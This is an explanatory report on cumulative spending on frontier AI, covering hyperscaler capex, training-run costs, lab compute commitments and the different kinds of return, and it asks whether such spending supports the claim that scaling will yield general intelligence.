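# Cumulative spending on frontier AI, its returns, and the claim that scaling will yield general intelligence

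## What counts as spending on frontier AI, and what counts as a return?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of developing them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering expert questions in science and summarising a contract. A handful of companies make the leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic do little else, Google and Meta run frontier laboratories inside much larger businesses, and xAI is now part of SpaceX. All of them depend on compute, the computing power used to train and run models, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations. Training produces a model, and inference is running it, for customers or for research. Much of the compute is in data centres belonging to hyperscalers, the companies that build and run data centres on the largest scale (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta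 and Oracle).

Scaling means developing models with more compute, more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but broadly the same methods, and models tend to improve as a result. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people, though definitions differ. The claim at issue is that scaling will eventually produce AGI. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe developers as betting that computing power will remain important. They think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, keep its present pace or accelerate dramatically.

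The claim includes no price or date. Someone could accept it and still think the present data centres are a bad investment, and a lab could make a large profit on models that never come near AGI. The phrase "broadly the same methods" is also loose. Developers can use extra compute to train a model, or to let a finished model work through more intermediate steps before it answers, which Bengio and colleagues call inference-time scaling. It seems reasonable to count both. But if the definition covered every future invention that ran on a great many chips, the claim would be impossible to refute.

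### Where the money goes

Servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre, according to *The finances of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research institute Epoch AI. Such a site (a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor) costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Besides servers, the up-front money buys networking equipment, the building, substations and cabling. The running costs in Epoch AI's model include electricity, maintenance, labour, taxes and water. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, gives a higher figure of $50 billion to $60 billion in total spending per gigawatt, according to Fortune (2026). The difference probably reflects scope as much as price, since Nvidia was describing a package that included software, operations and financing.

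A lab that rents its computers pays these costs through its rental bill. Epoch AI has broken down the 2025 expenses of Anthropic and two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. In the table, R&D compute covers training and research experiments.

| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, first nine months | Z.ai, first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
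| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

Compute made up about 70% of Anthropic's spending and around 60% of spending at the two Chinese companies. The Chinese figures come from stock-exchange filings. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of the company's projections, and Epoch calls them somewhat speculative.

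When people quote the cost of training a model, they often mean only the final run, which produces the released version and accounts for a small part of R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 and, over slightly later periods, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, so its final runs cost around $500 million. The other roughly $4.5 billion went on work such as trial runs at various scales, synthetic data (training material that models generate) and basic research.

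Nor are dollars and operations interchangeable. To price a training run, Denain and Wu use this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. On chips that peak at about 10¹⁵ operations a second and rent for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $16 million at 35% utilisation and about $37 million at 15%. A run of that size is at the low end of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. Chips generally sit idle more during experiments than during final runs, so a dollar of research tends to buy fewer operations than a dollar of final training.

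### Capital, running costs and cash

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Operating expense is the cost of what a company uses up, such as salaries, electricity and rented computers. One company's operating expense often pays for another's capex. Anthropic had capex of only $482 million in the first half of 2026, according to the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Its compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter alone, but it was renting that compute, so the chips were recorded as other companies' assets. This is starting to change. Under a scheme called Anthropic Direct, the company equips data centres for its own use while partners supply the site and the power (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic's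 capex could therefore jump without a similar jump in its use of compute.

Depreciation is an asset's yearly loss of value as it ages or as better ones become available. Accountants spread the price of a chip over its expected life, so a $30,000 chip with a five-year life costs $6,000 a year on paper, although the buyer pays the full price upfront. The expected life is a guess, and it strongly affects the yearly cost. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of its one-gigawatt data centre, including a charge for the capital tied up in it, at about $7 billion if the computing equipment lasts seven years and about $13 billion if it lasts three.

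Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its capex. Anthropic's operations generated $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, leaving about $3.45 billion after capex. Under standard accounting rules, it reported a loss of $80 billion for the same period. Nearly all of that loss came from a non-cash change in the value of its convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can turn into shares. Neither figure measures what Anthropic spent on AI. Cash capex can also lag well behind the capacity a hyperscaler adds, because a finance lease, as Epoch AI points out, commits the company to future payments but takes little cash at signing.

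### Raised, spent, committed, forecast

Headlines about AI money mix four kinds of figure, and Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 supplied examples of most of them.

Money raised is what investors hand over. Anthropic (2026) put the gross proceeds of its public offering at about $93.5 billion. It received $91.6 billion of that before fees, and the rest went to selling shareholders. A concurrent private sale of shares brought in another $26.0 billion. The company can later spend what it received or keep it in reserve.

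Money spent is the cash paid out, or the expense recorded in the accounts, over a stated period. For example, Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, gives Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the third quarter of 2026 as $9.863 billion.

Money committed means contracted or announced future payments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports one such total. Of that sum, $451.6 billion falls due before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. The total is about ninety times a quarterly bill of $9.9 billion, but it covers some nineteen years rather than three months.

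Commitments also vary in firmness and scope. Forlini counted $542 billion to $567 billion for future compute and infrastructure. Tully counted seven contracts worth $630 billion, of which 70% by value cannot be cancelled. Those totals and the $900.9 billion all describe the same company within a three-week period. Some reported sums shrink before a deal is signed. In early August 2026, DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026) relayed reports that Nvidia might give OpenAI almost $250 billion in financial guarantees for a data-centre project. Later that month, Fortune reported that the deal was $145 billion smaller than earlier reports had suggested. A guarantee also costs the guarantor nothing unless the other party fails to pay.

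Money forecast is an estimate of future spending, and it binds nobody. For example, Goldman Sachs expects about $7.6 trillion of AI capex from 2026 to 2031, as cited by R&D World. A forecast like this already includes many existing commitments. Those commitments later become spending, and companies pay for part of it with money raised. Adding the four kinds together would therefore count some dollars four times.

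### Counting the same money twice

The same money can produce different spending totals, depending on which transactions are counted. Suppose an investor gives a lab $10 billion, the lab pays all of it to a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company spends all of it on chips. Adding up every transaction gives $30 billion. Leaving out the investment, because financing is not spending, gives $20 billion, which is the lab's operating expense plus the cloud company's capital expenditure. Counting only the chips gives $10 billion.

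The hyperscalers' capex bought $10 billion of new hardware, and the lab's compute bill, a separate measure, is the $10 billion it costs to run the lab. Adding the two gives $20 billion, which is not a meaningful measure of spending.

If the investor is the chip maker, its $10 billion comes back to it as sales. The chips cost real money to make, but no outsider has yet paid for anything. Roughly similar arrangements are common. The buyers in Anthropic's $26.0 billion private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC, all of which sell chips, memory or computing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute, hold stakes in it, compete with it and buy its models, as Forlini notes. OpenAI's costs in 2025 came to $34 billion, and close to half went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier and a major investor, according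 to the capefearadvisors newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on press reports of the audited accounts. It is not improper for a supplier with cash to finance a customer who is short of it, but the supplier's sales are then weaker evidence of outside demand. DW also warns that trouble at one company can spread to the others.

Even an accurate count of spending on chips and buildings covers more than frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably had less than half. Much of the rest ran other companies' models, or the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media. Total AI capital spending therefore overstates spending on frontier AI. The labs' own bills probably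 understate it while suppliers are building new data centres for them, because a lab generally starts paying for a data centre only once it can use it.

### Three kinds of return

Spending on frontier AI can bring three kinds of return. The first is greater capability, which researchers measure by models' test scores or the length of the tasks they complete. The second is a private return, meaning revenue and eventually profit for the companies that paid. The third is a social return, meaning more output and welfare for people in general, minus any harms.

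Private and social returns can differ. Denain and Wu observe that a competitor who learns from the frontier what works could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost. They cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models. Anthropic's shareholders earn little from that, but MiniMax's customers may get a better or cheaper model, so the social return on Anthropic's research could exceed the private one. The private return can also exceed the social one. A lab that spends heavily to win customers from an equally good rival may profit without adding much to anyone's output.

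Figures for private returns can also mislead, even though these returns seem easy to measure. Companies often quote run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, while its revenue for the year was about $4.5 billion. Both figures can be right because the company's revenue was much higher in December than in January.

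Revenue is also hard to compare across labs because they count cloud sales differently. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that when a customer uses a lab's model through a cloud partner such as Amazon or Microsoft, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue and then pays the partner, whereas OpenAI counted only 20% of it before 2026. Nor is revenue the same as profit. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion.

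### Average and marginal returns

An average return is everything gained divided by everything spent. A marginal return is what the latest addition to spending brought in. Suppose a lab's first $10 billion of compute earns $30 billion, the next $10 billion earns $15 billion, and a third $10 billion earns $8 billion. Returns are diminishing because each step earns less than the one before, but the second step was still well worth taking. The third lost $2 billion. The average return on the full $30 billion is still $1.77 per dollar, so the average alone doesn't show that the last step lost money.

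This can be roughly calculated from Anthropic's accounts. In the second quarter of 2026, the company had revenue of $11.6 billion and compute costs of $5.6 billion, or $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute. In the third quarter, by Sacra's figures, the ratio fell to 1.72, which implies revenue of about $17.0 billion. Compute costs therefore rose by $4.3 billion and revenue by $5.4 billion, or around $1.25 of revenue for each added dollar of compute. That is well below the average for either quarter. The added revenue still exceeded the cost of the added compute, but it may not have covered all the other costs of earning it.

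The $1.25 figure is an unreliable estimate of the marginal return. Anthropic attributed the fall in its margin mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. Some of its compute also doesn't serve customers, and presumably goes into models that have yet to earn anything. The same calculation for the previous quarter gives about $3. Returns in capability are even harder to measure, because a gain on a test has no price to compare with the cost of the compute. A lab could be right to pay for another doubling of compute even if it raises a test score by less than the previous doubling did, because the last few points might make a model reliable enough for customers to give it their work.

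## How much has been spent so far?

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle pay for most of the data centres behind frontier AI. All five publish accounts, so their capex is the most reliable starting point. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) takes the figures below for 2022 to 2025 from annual reports, and those for 2026 from forecasts the companies gave investors early in the year. Microsoft files no such forecast, so the paper estimates its 2026 capex from quarterly results and analysts' reports.

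| Billions of dollars | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 |

Spending hardly moved between 2022 and 2023, even though OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Data centres take a long time to plan. Google's construction did not speed up noticeably until more than a year after ChatGPT's release, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, an annual tally by the blogger Charles Fitzgerald. Meta and AWS, Amazon's cloud division, cut their capex in 2023. The five-company total rose by 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025, and the forecasts imply a further 98% rise in 2026.

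### Warehouses, leases and financial years

The table covers everything the companies built, whether or not it was for AI. This matters most for Amazon, which also builds warehouses and a satellite network. Platformonomics attributes $96.5 billion of the $134.7 billion Amazon spent in 2025 to AWS, which leaves $38.2 billion for everything else.

Leases have the opposite effect, because most of these companies leave equipment on finance leases out of their cash capex. Platformonomics includes that equipment and counts by calendar year, which puts Microsoft's 2025 spending at $118 billion. The Wachters' table gives $65 billion for Microsoft's financial year, which ended in June. Finance leases probably explain about $29 billion of the gap. The remaining $24 billion or so seems to come from the six-month difference in dates, because Microsoft's spending was rising quickly.

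The table also omits six months of spending for both Microsoft and Oracle. The 2025 column ends in June 2025 for Microsoft and in May for Oracle, while the 2026 column starts in January 2026 for Microsoft and in December 2025 for Oracle. Based on the quarterly results in the Wachters' appendix, Microsoft spent about $49 billion in its missing half-year and Oracle about $21 billion. Adding up the columns through 2026 therefore leaves out about $70 billion. The 98% growth forecast for 2026 is also somewhat exaggerated, because it covers eighteen months of growth for these two companies instead of twelve.

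Oracle's figure is low for another reason. Its reported capex excludes chips that some customers buy themselves or pay for in advance. Wachter and Wachter estimate that, when building is at its peak, the computing capacity in Oracle's data centres could be 1.3 to 2 times what its capex implies.

Besides the five companies, the Wachters count xAI and four "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI computing (CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN and Lambda). Together, xAI and the neoclouds had capex of about $4 billion in 2023, $17 billion in 2024 and $41 billion in 2025, with about $95 billion forecast for 2026. The figures for Crusoe and Lambda are less reliable because both are private and the Wachters had to use press reports. When a hyperscaler rents computers from CoreWeave, it records the rent as an operating expense, so adding CoreWeave's capex to the five-company total doesn't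 count the same chips twice. Double counting could occur with a data-centre landlord whose tenant treats the contract as a finance lease, so the Wachters leave out two such landlords, Applied Digital and Hut 8.

### The third quarter of 2026

The forecasts in the table now look low. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports more than $210 billion of capex at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies spent $251 billion in all of 2024. They had spent more than $515 billion in 2026 by the end of September, and their guidance (the forecasts they give investors) adds up to $720 billion to $740 billion for the year, while the Wachters forecast $690 billion. If Oracle's figure is still $65 billion, the five-company total would be about $795 billion.

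About $205 billion to $225 billion of that is expected spending for the fourth quarter, which has not ended. Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, although Meta raised the low end of its forecast by $5 billion.

Amazon's spending outside its cloud business has grown too. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, including $51.1 billion (about 65%) on AWS. The other $27.6 billion is nearly as much as it spent outside AWS in all of 2025. Calling the four companies' $210 billion "AI spending" counts that $27.6 billion as well.

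### From capital spending to AI spending

The five companies' total capex was $531 billion from 2022 to 2024, or $912 billion including 2025. Vanguard's series, *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, totals $970 billion for the same four years. The gap is about what one would expect from differences in how leases and financial years are treated. So "nearly a trillion dollars by the end of 2025" fairly describes what large technology companies spent on buildings and equipment of every kind.

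The share spent on AI is harder to determine. A crude method is to assume the companies would have spent the 2022 total anyway and count only the excess.

| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capex | 226 | 381 | 755 |
| Excess over the 2022 level of 155 | 71 | 226 | 600 |
| Running total of the excess | 71 | 297 | 897 |

On this measure, the AI boom had cost about $300 billion by the end of 2025, and 2026 alone would add twice as much. The newer guidance raises the excess for 2026 to about $640 billion.

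By Fitzgerald's counts, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent about $1.18 trillion between January 2024 and September 2026. At their 2022 rate of $150 billion a year, they would have spent about $410 billion, or roughly $770 billion less. The excess is probably overstated a little, because Fitzgerald counts finance leases and the 2022 figure mostly doesn't.

The method may underestimate AI spending, because the companies were already buying some AI hardware in 2022 and may since have moved part of their old budgets to AI. It may instead overestimate the spending, because their ordinary cloud business would have grown anyway and some of Amazon's increase went on things like satellites. For 2024 and 2025 together, the true figure is probably between the excess of about $300 billion and the full capex of $607 billion, which is a wide range but narrow enough to check some well-known claims.

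Gary Marcus (2025) wrote in February 2025, in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now is that…*, that "on the order of half a trillion dollars" had gone into the idea that more data and chips would yield AGI. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of that idea, gave no breakdown. The closest figure in the five companies' accounts is their $531 billion of capex from 2022 to 2024, but that includes all the warehouses and ordinary cloud servers they bought. Their capex above the 2022 level came to only $71 billion over the same period. Half a trillion was probably several times too high as a measure of money spent on scaling up AI.

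By November 2025 the estimate had doubled. Marcus, in *A trillion dollars is a terrible thing to waste*, called it a back-of-the-envelope figure and said that much of the money had gone to Nvidia chips and "massive salaries". Again the total is about right for capex of all kinds, since the five companies' $912 billion plus about $62 billion from xAI and the neoclouds comes to $974 billion for 2022 to 2025. Spending above the 2022 level was less than a third of that. Salaries are far too small to make up the difference, as Anthropic's entire bill for staff and other non-compute costs in 2025 was $2.9 billion.

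Marcus also quotes an article in The Atlantic with a lower estimate of $560 billion in AI-related capex by Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Tesla over 2024 and 2025. The first four companies' total capex in those years was $667 billion, so the estimate implies that more than four-fifths of it was for AI, which seems high. Even so, the estimate is little more than half of Marcus's $1 trillion.

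With the 2026 forecasts included, the five companies' excess since the start of 2024 comes to about $900 billion, and xAI and the neoclouds bring it to about $1.05 trillion. The claim of a trillion dollars in extra spending on AI infrastructure will therefore be reasonable by the end of 2026 if the companies meet their guidance. It is less clear that they spent the money to reach AGI, because the same data centres also run ordinary cloud services, search and advertising.

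Fitzgerald gives a still larger figure, "over $2 trillion", for the lifetime capex of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, counted from 2001. The total had reached $1.6 trillion by the end of 2025, and the $515 billion from the first nine months of 2026 takes it past $2.1 trillion. It is a poor measure of what the boom has cost because it includes two decades of spending on search engines, social networks and parcel depots. It does give some indication of the boom's speed, since about 44% of it dates from 2025 and 2026. According to an earlier edition, Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025), Amazon, Google and Microsoft passed their first trillion dollars of the century in 2024.

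### Why some totals are larger still

TrendForce, a market research firm, adds four Chinese companies, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, to the usual five. It has repeatedly raised its forecast for their combined capital spending in 2026. The forecast was about $830 billion in May, according to TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx of Top Nine* (2026), and had passed $886.7 billion by August, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026). By October it was $957 billion, more than double the 2025 level, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The five North American companies made up nearly 90% of the August total, or just under $800 billion, which is close to the $795 billion implied by their own guidance. The Chinese companies' share, roughly $90 billion, accounted for most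 of the difference between the August total and that guidance.

Gartner, another research firm, reports much larger totals because it estimates what the whole world spends on AI products and services. In May, Gartner (2026) put the total at $1.76 trillion for 2025 and $2.60 trillion for 2026. Its November update raised the 2026 figure to $2.75 trillion. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reproduced the breakdown in *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (2026), with $1.56 trillion for infrastructure, $576 billion for services and $458 billion for software. Most of the remainder is cybersecurity, AI agents, generative AI models and tools for developers.

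Even the infrastructure part is about twice the hyperscalers' capex. According to Gartner's November figures, AI servers account for only $527.6 billion of it. The category also covers networks, chips, devices and rented cloud computing. It seems to include both a cloud company's purchase of a server and a customer's rent for that server, so the total may count some hardware twice. That is acceptable for measuring how much suppliers can sell, but it makes the figure unsuitable for measuring what AI has cost.

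Generative AI models make up $28 billion of Gartner's total for 2026, or about 1%. Anthropic alone had revenue of roughly $28.6 billion in the second and third quarters of that year. Gartner must therefore be counting much of the labs' revenue under other headings, presumably software or agents, so its "models" line doesn't measure spending on frontier AI.

Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* puts investment in AI companies in 2025 at $581.7 billion by its broadest measure, 130% more than in 2024. About $214 billion of that was mergers and acquisitions, which change who owns a company and don't in themselves pay for chips. Private investment, meaning funding rounds for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013, came to $344.7 billion. Roughly half of this, $170.9 billion, went to generative AI companies, whose models produce text, images or code. The rest went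 to companies working on products such as self-driving cars, medical software and drug research.

These figures measure money raised rather than spent. They exclude what Alphabet and Meta spend on data centres from their own profits, and the estimated $184 billion that Chinese state funds put into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

Private investment of about $369 billion from 2022 to 2024, plus the $71 billion of excess capex in 2024, comes to $440 billion, which is also close to Marcus's half a trillion. That total is too broad, because generative AI companies received well under half of the private investment in 2024. It also counts money twice wherever a lab passed the money it raised on to a cloud company.

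### What it costs to develop the models

All these totals are much larger than the cost of developing frontier models. The standard method for costing a training run comes from Epoch AI, where Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, estimated costs for 45 models. Each had been among the ten that used the most training compute when it came out. The researchers worked out how many chips each run had used and for how long, and charged the run for the share of the chips' value that it used up. They then added 23% for the network connecting the chips, plus the cost of electricity. In simplified form:

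cost = chip-hours × (chip price ÷ working life in hours) × 1.23 + electricity

Suppose a lab trains a model on 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 43.2 million chip-hours. A $30,000 chip that lasts five years loses about 68 cents of value an hour, so the hardware costs about $30 million, or $36 million with networking. Buying the chips would have cost $600 million, but the lab can use them for other work for the rest of the five years. Renting the same chips at $2 an hour would cost $86 million. Cottier and colleagues also tried the rental method and got costs about twice as high on average, because the rental price covers more than the hardware's loss of value. Both methods are valid, but someone comparing two published training costs needs to know which method each used.

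The cost of a frontier training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 under the first method (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1) and by a factor of 2.6 under the rental method. At these rates, the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

The estimates for four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B) also include experiments and the pay of research staff. Hardware made up 47% to 67% of the cost of developing these models, staff 29% to 49%, and energy 2% to 6%. Staff pay includes equity, which can be worth a great deal at a fast-growing lab. Anthropic's 2025 expenses were roughly similar, with staff and other costs making up 41% of the total excluding inference, though some of those staff did no research.

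More recent costs of single runs are mostly guesswork. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent around $500 million on all its final runs in 2024. If that total grew 2.4-fold each year, it would have reached $1.2 billion in 2025 and $2.9 billion in 2026. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute, about $8.3 billion in 2025, gives a similar estimate for that year. If final runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of it (the range Denain and Wu found across three developers), they cost $0.8 billion to $1.9 billion. A single run would have cost less than the year's total, so a billion-dollar run was plausible by 2025 but far from certain.

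It is also getting harder to say where a training run ends. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after a model's initial training. An estimate that covers only initial training therefore leaves out a growing part of the work.

Even with inference included, most of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending went to research other than final training runs. Stanford HAI, using Epoch AI's data, puts the total at $5.8 billion, including about $4 billion for R&D (somewhat less than Denain and Wu's figure). Subtracting a tenth of the R&D spending for final runs leaves $3.6 billion, about 62% of the total.

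The balance then shifted towards serving customers:

| Billions of dollars | R&D compute | Inference compute | Total | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 69% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 16.3 | 51% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 6.8 | 60% |

OpenAI's R&D compute roughly doubled in 2025, while its inference compute more than quadrupled. Only R&D compute is clearly a cost of developing better models. Inference is closer to a cost of sales, although OpenAI also serves many people for free. The split between R&D and inference may well have changed again since then, because Anthropic spent more on compute in the third quarter of 2026 ($9.9 billion) than in all of 2025.

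OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $12.4 billion on R&D compute in 2025, about 3% of the five hyperscalers' capex that year. Google, Meta and xAI also run frontier labs, but their compute spending is harder to see from outside. If each of them spent as much as OpenAI did on research and inference combined, the five labs' compute would have cost about $72 billion, less than a fifth of the hyperscalers' capex.

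The comparison makes the labs look smaller than they are, because their suppliers build for them first and bill them later. A hyperscaler might not have bought some of its chips if a lab hadn't promised to rent them.

This table lists the main estimates, many of which overlap.

| Estimate | Period | What it includes | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and Wachter, five companies | 2022–2025 | All capex, including warehouses | $912 billion |
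| The same, excess over the 2022 level | 2024–2025 | A rough measure of extra spending on AI | $297 billion |
| The same, with forecasts | 2024–2026 | As above | About $900 billion |
| Wachter and Wachter, xAI and four neoclouds | 2023–2025 | Capex outside the five companies | About $62 billion |
| Fitzgerald, four companies | January–September 2026 | All capex, with finance leases | Over $515 billion |
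| Fitzgerald, four companies | 2001–September 2026 | Lifetime capex of every kind | Over $2 trillion |
| Marcus, February 2025 | Not stated | Investment in the scaling idea, with no breakdown | About $500 billion |
| Marcus, November 2025 | Not stated | Much of it chips and salaries | About $1 trillion |
| TrendForce, in Telecompaper | 2026 (forecast) | All capex of nine American and Chinese companies | $957 billion |
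| Gartner, in IT之家 | 2026 (forecast) | Worldwide sales of AI infrastructure, services and software | $2.75 trillion |
| Stanford HAI, private investment | 2025 | Money raised by AI companies of all kinds | $344.7 billion |
| Stanford HAI, OpenAI and Anthropic | 2025 | Compute for research and inference | $23.1 billion |
| The same, research only | 2025 | Compute for experiments and training | $12.4 billion |
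| Denain and Wu, OpenAI | 2024 | Final training runs only | About $0.5 billion |

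## How much more is said to be needed?

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was looking for investors in a plan to expand the world's chip-making capacity that could cost $5 trillion to $7 trillion. The plan never led to a contract, and much of the money would have gone into chip factories rather than data centres.

Altman announced a more definite project, Stargate, at the White House on 21 January 2025, alongside Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle. According to the website Neuron Makers, the partners proposed to spend $500 billion over four years on American data centres for OpenAI, including $100 billion immediately. SoftBank would lead the financing, and Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX would also put in equity. Parts of the plan have since become contracts, notably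 OpenAI's agreement to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle.

By autumn 2025, companies had announced plans for more than $1 trillion of future data centres, according to US Federal Reserve economists Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues. Around the same time, Altman gave a larger figure for OpenAI alone.

### OpenAI's revisions

Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years. In February 2026 the company gave investors a target of about $600 billion in compute spending by 2030, which it presented as more moderate, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). By July the projection had risen to $750 billion, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). A presentation that OpenAI prepared that month for a computing deal gave a higher figure,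 $856 billion, which the Financial Times published in September.

| Date of figure | Billions of dollars | Period | Description | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1,400 | Eight years | Commitments | 175 |
| February 2026 | 600 | To 2030 | Compute | 120 |
| July 2026 | 750 | To 2030 | Compute | 150 |
| July 2026 (presentation) | 856 | 2026–2030 | Computing power and infrastructure | 171 |

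The averages assume that "to 2030" means the five years from 2026 to 2030. OpenAI's total fell by 57% between November and February, but on that assumption its yearly average fell by only 31%. Even 31% probably exaggerates the cut, because OpenAI's spending is rising and the eight-year November total includes three late, expensive years that the five-year February total leaves out. By July the average was almost back to its November level.

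The descriptions changed too. Stan warns that "compute" and "computing power and infrastructure" may not be the same category, so part of the 43% rise from $600 billion to $856 billion may come from a change in definition. Infrastructure could include buildings and power equipment that partners pay for first and OpenAI rents later. Partners do finance much of the construction, which is how OpenAI could project a smaller cash burn in July than in May while its compute figure rose. The $750 billion figure is probably more comparable to February's $600 billion, since both describe compute, and it suggests a real increase of about a quarter.

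Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, estimated how much OpenAI has signed for, which none of these totals shows. He reviewed the company's disclosed computing agreements one at a time and estimated that they would cost $614 billion by 2030, according to *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026). The largest are with Oracle (about $300 billion), Microsoft ($250 billion) and Amazon ($138 billion), and they typically run for five to eight years. A contract with CoreWeave is worth up to $22.4 billion, but that amount is not guaranteed.

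Those four contracts add up to about $710 billion. Moerdler expects yearly spending to peak at $184 billion in 2031, bringing the running total to almost $800 billion, so his list must include other agreements. He assumes every contract stays on schedule. Late construction, cancellations or changes in who buys the hardware would reduce or postpone the spending. OpenAI generally owes the money only as suppliers deliver the capacity.

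His estimate is $242 billion below the figure in the July presentation. Some of that difference may again come from different definitions, but much of it is probably capacity that OpenAI wants but hasn't publicly contracted for. The four contracts total about half of Altman's $1.4 trillion, which presumably included looser agreements that would have been easier to drop when the company reset its target in February.

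### Anthropic, Alphabet and the overlaps

Anthropic's figures are easier to establish because they come from securities filings. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments in its filing of 2 November 2026, and raised the total to $900.9 billion in an amendment eight days later. Unlike OpenAI's $856 billion, which is a projection, these are contractual commitments. EconoTimes describes them as purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing.

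The payments due total $70.7 billion in the first twelve months, then average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030 and about $30 billion a year from 2031 to 2045. They fall after 2030 because Anthropic has so far signed for less compute, which doesn't mean it expects to need less in the 2030s.

The contracts are also poor evidence of how much compute Anthropic will need. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. If demand slows, the company will still owe its suppliers.

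Alphabet has $924 billion of purchase commitments. These probably overlap with Anthropic's, because Google may order chips and electricity to provide the capacity Anthropic has promised to pay for. OpenAI's contract with Oracle also overlaps with other figures. It is part of both Stargate and OpenAI's compute total, and it pays for data centres that appear in Oracle's capex.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's bills can reasonably be added together, since the two labs buy their capacity separately. OpenAI's projected $856 billion and the $451.6 billion that Anthropic owes before the end of 2030 come to about $1.3 trillion. This total mixes a projection with signed contracts, and Anthropic will probably sign more.

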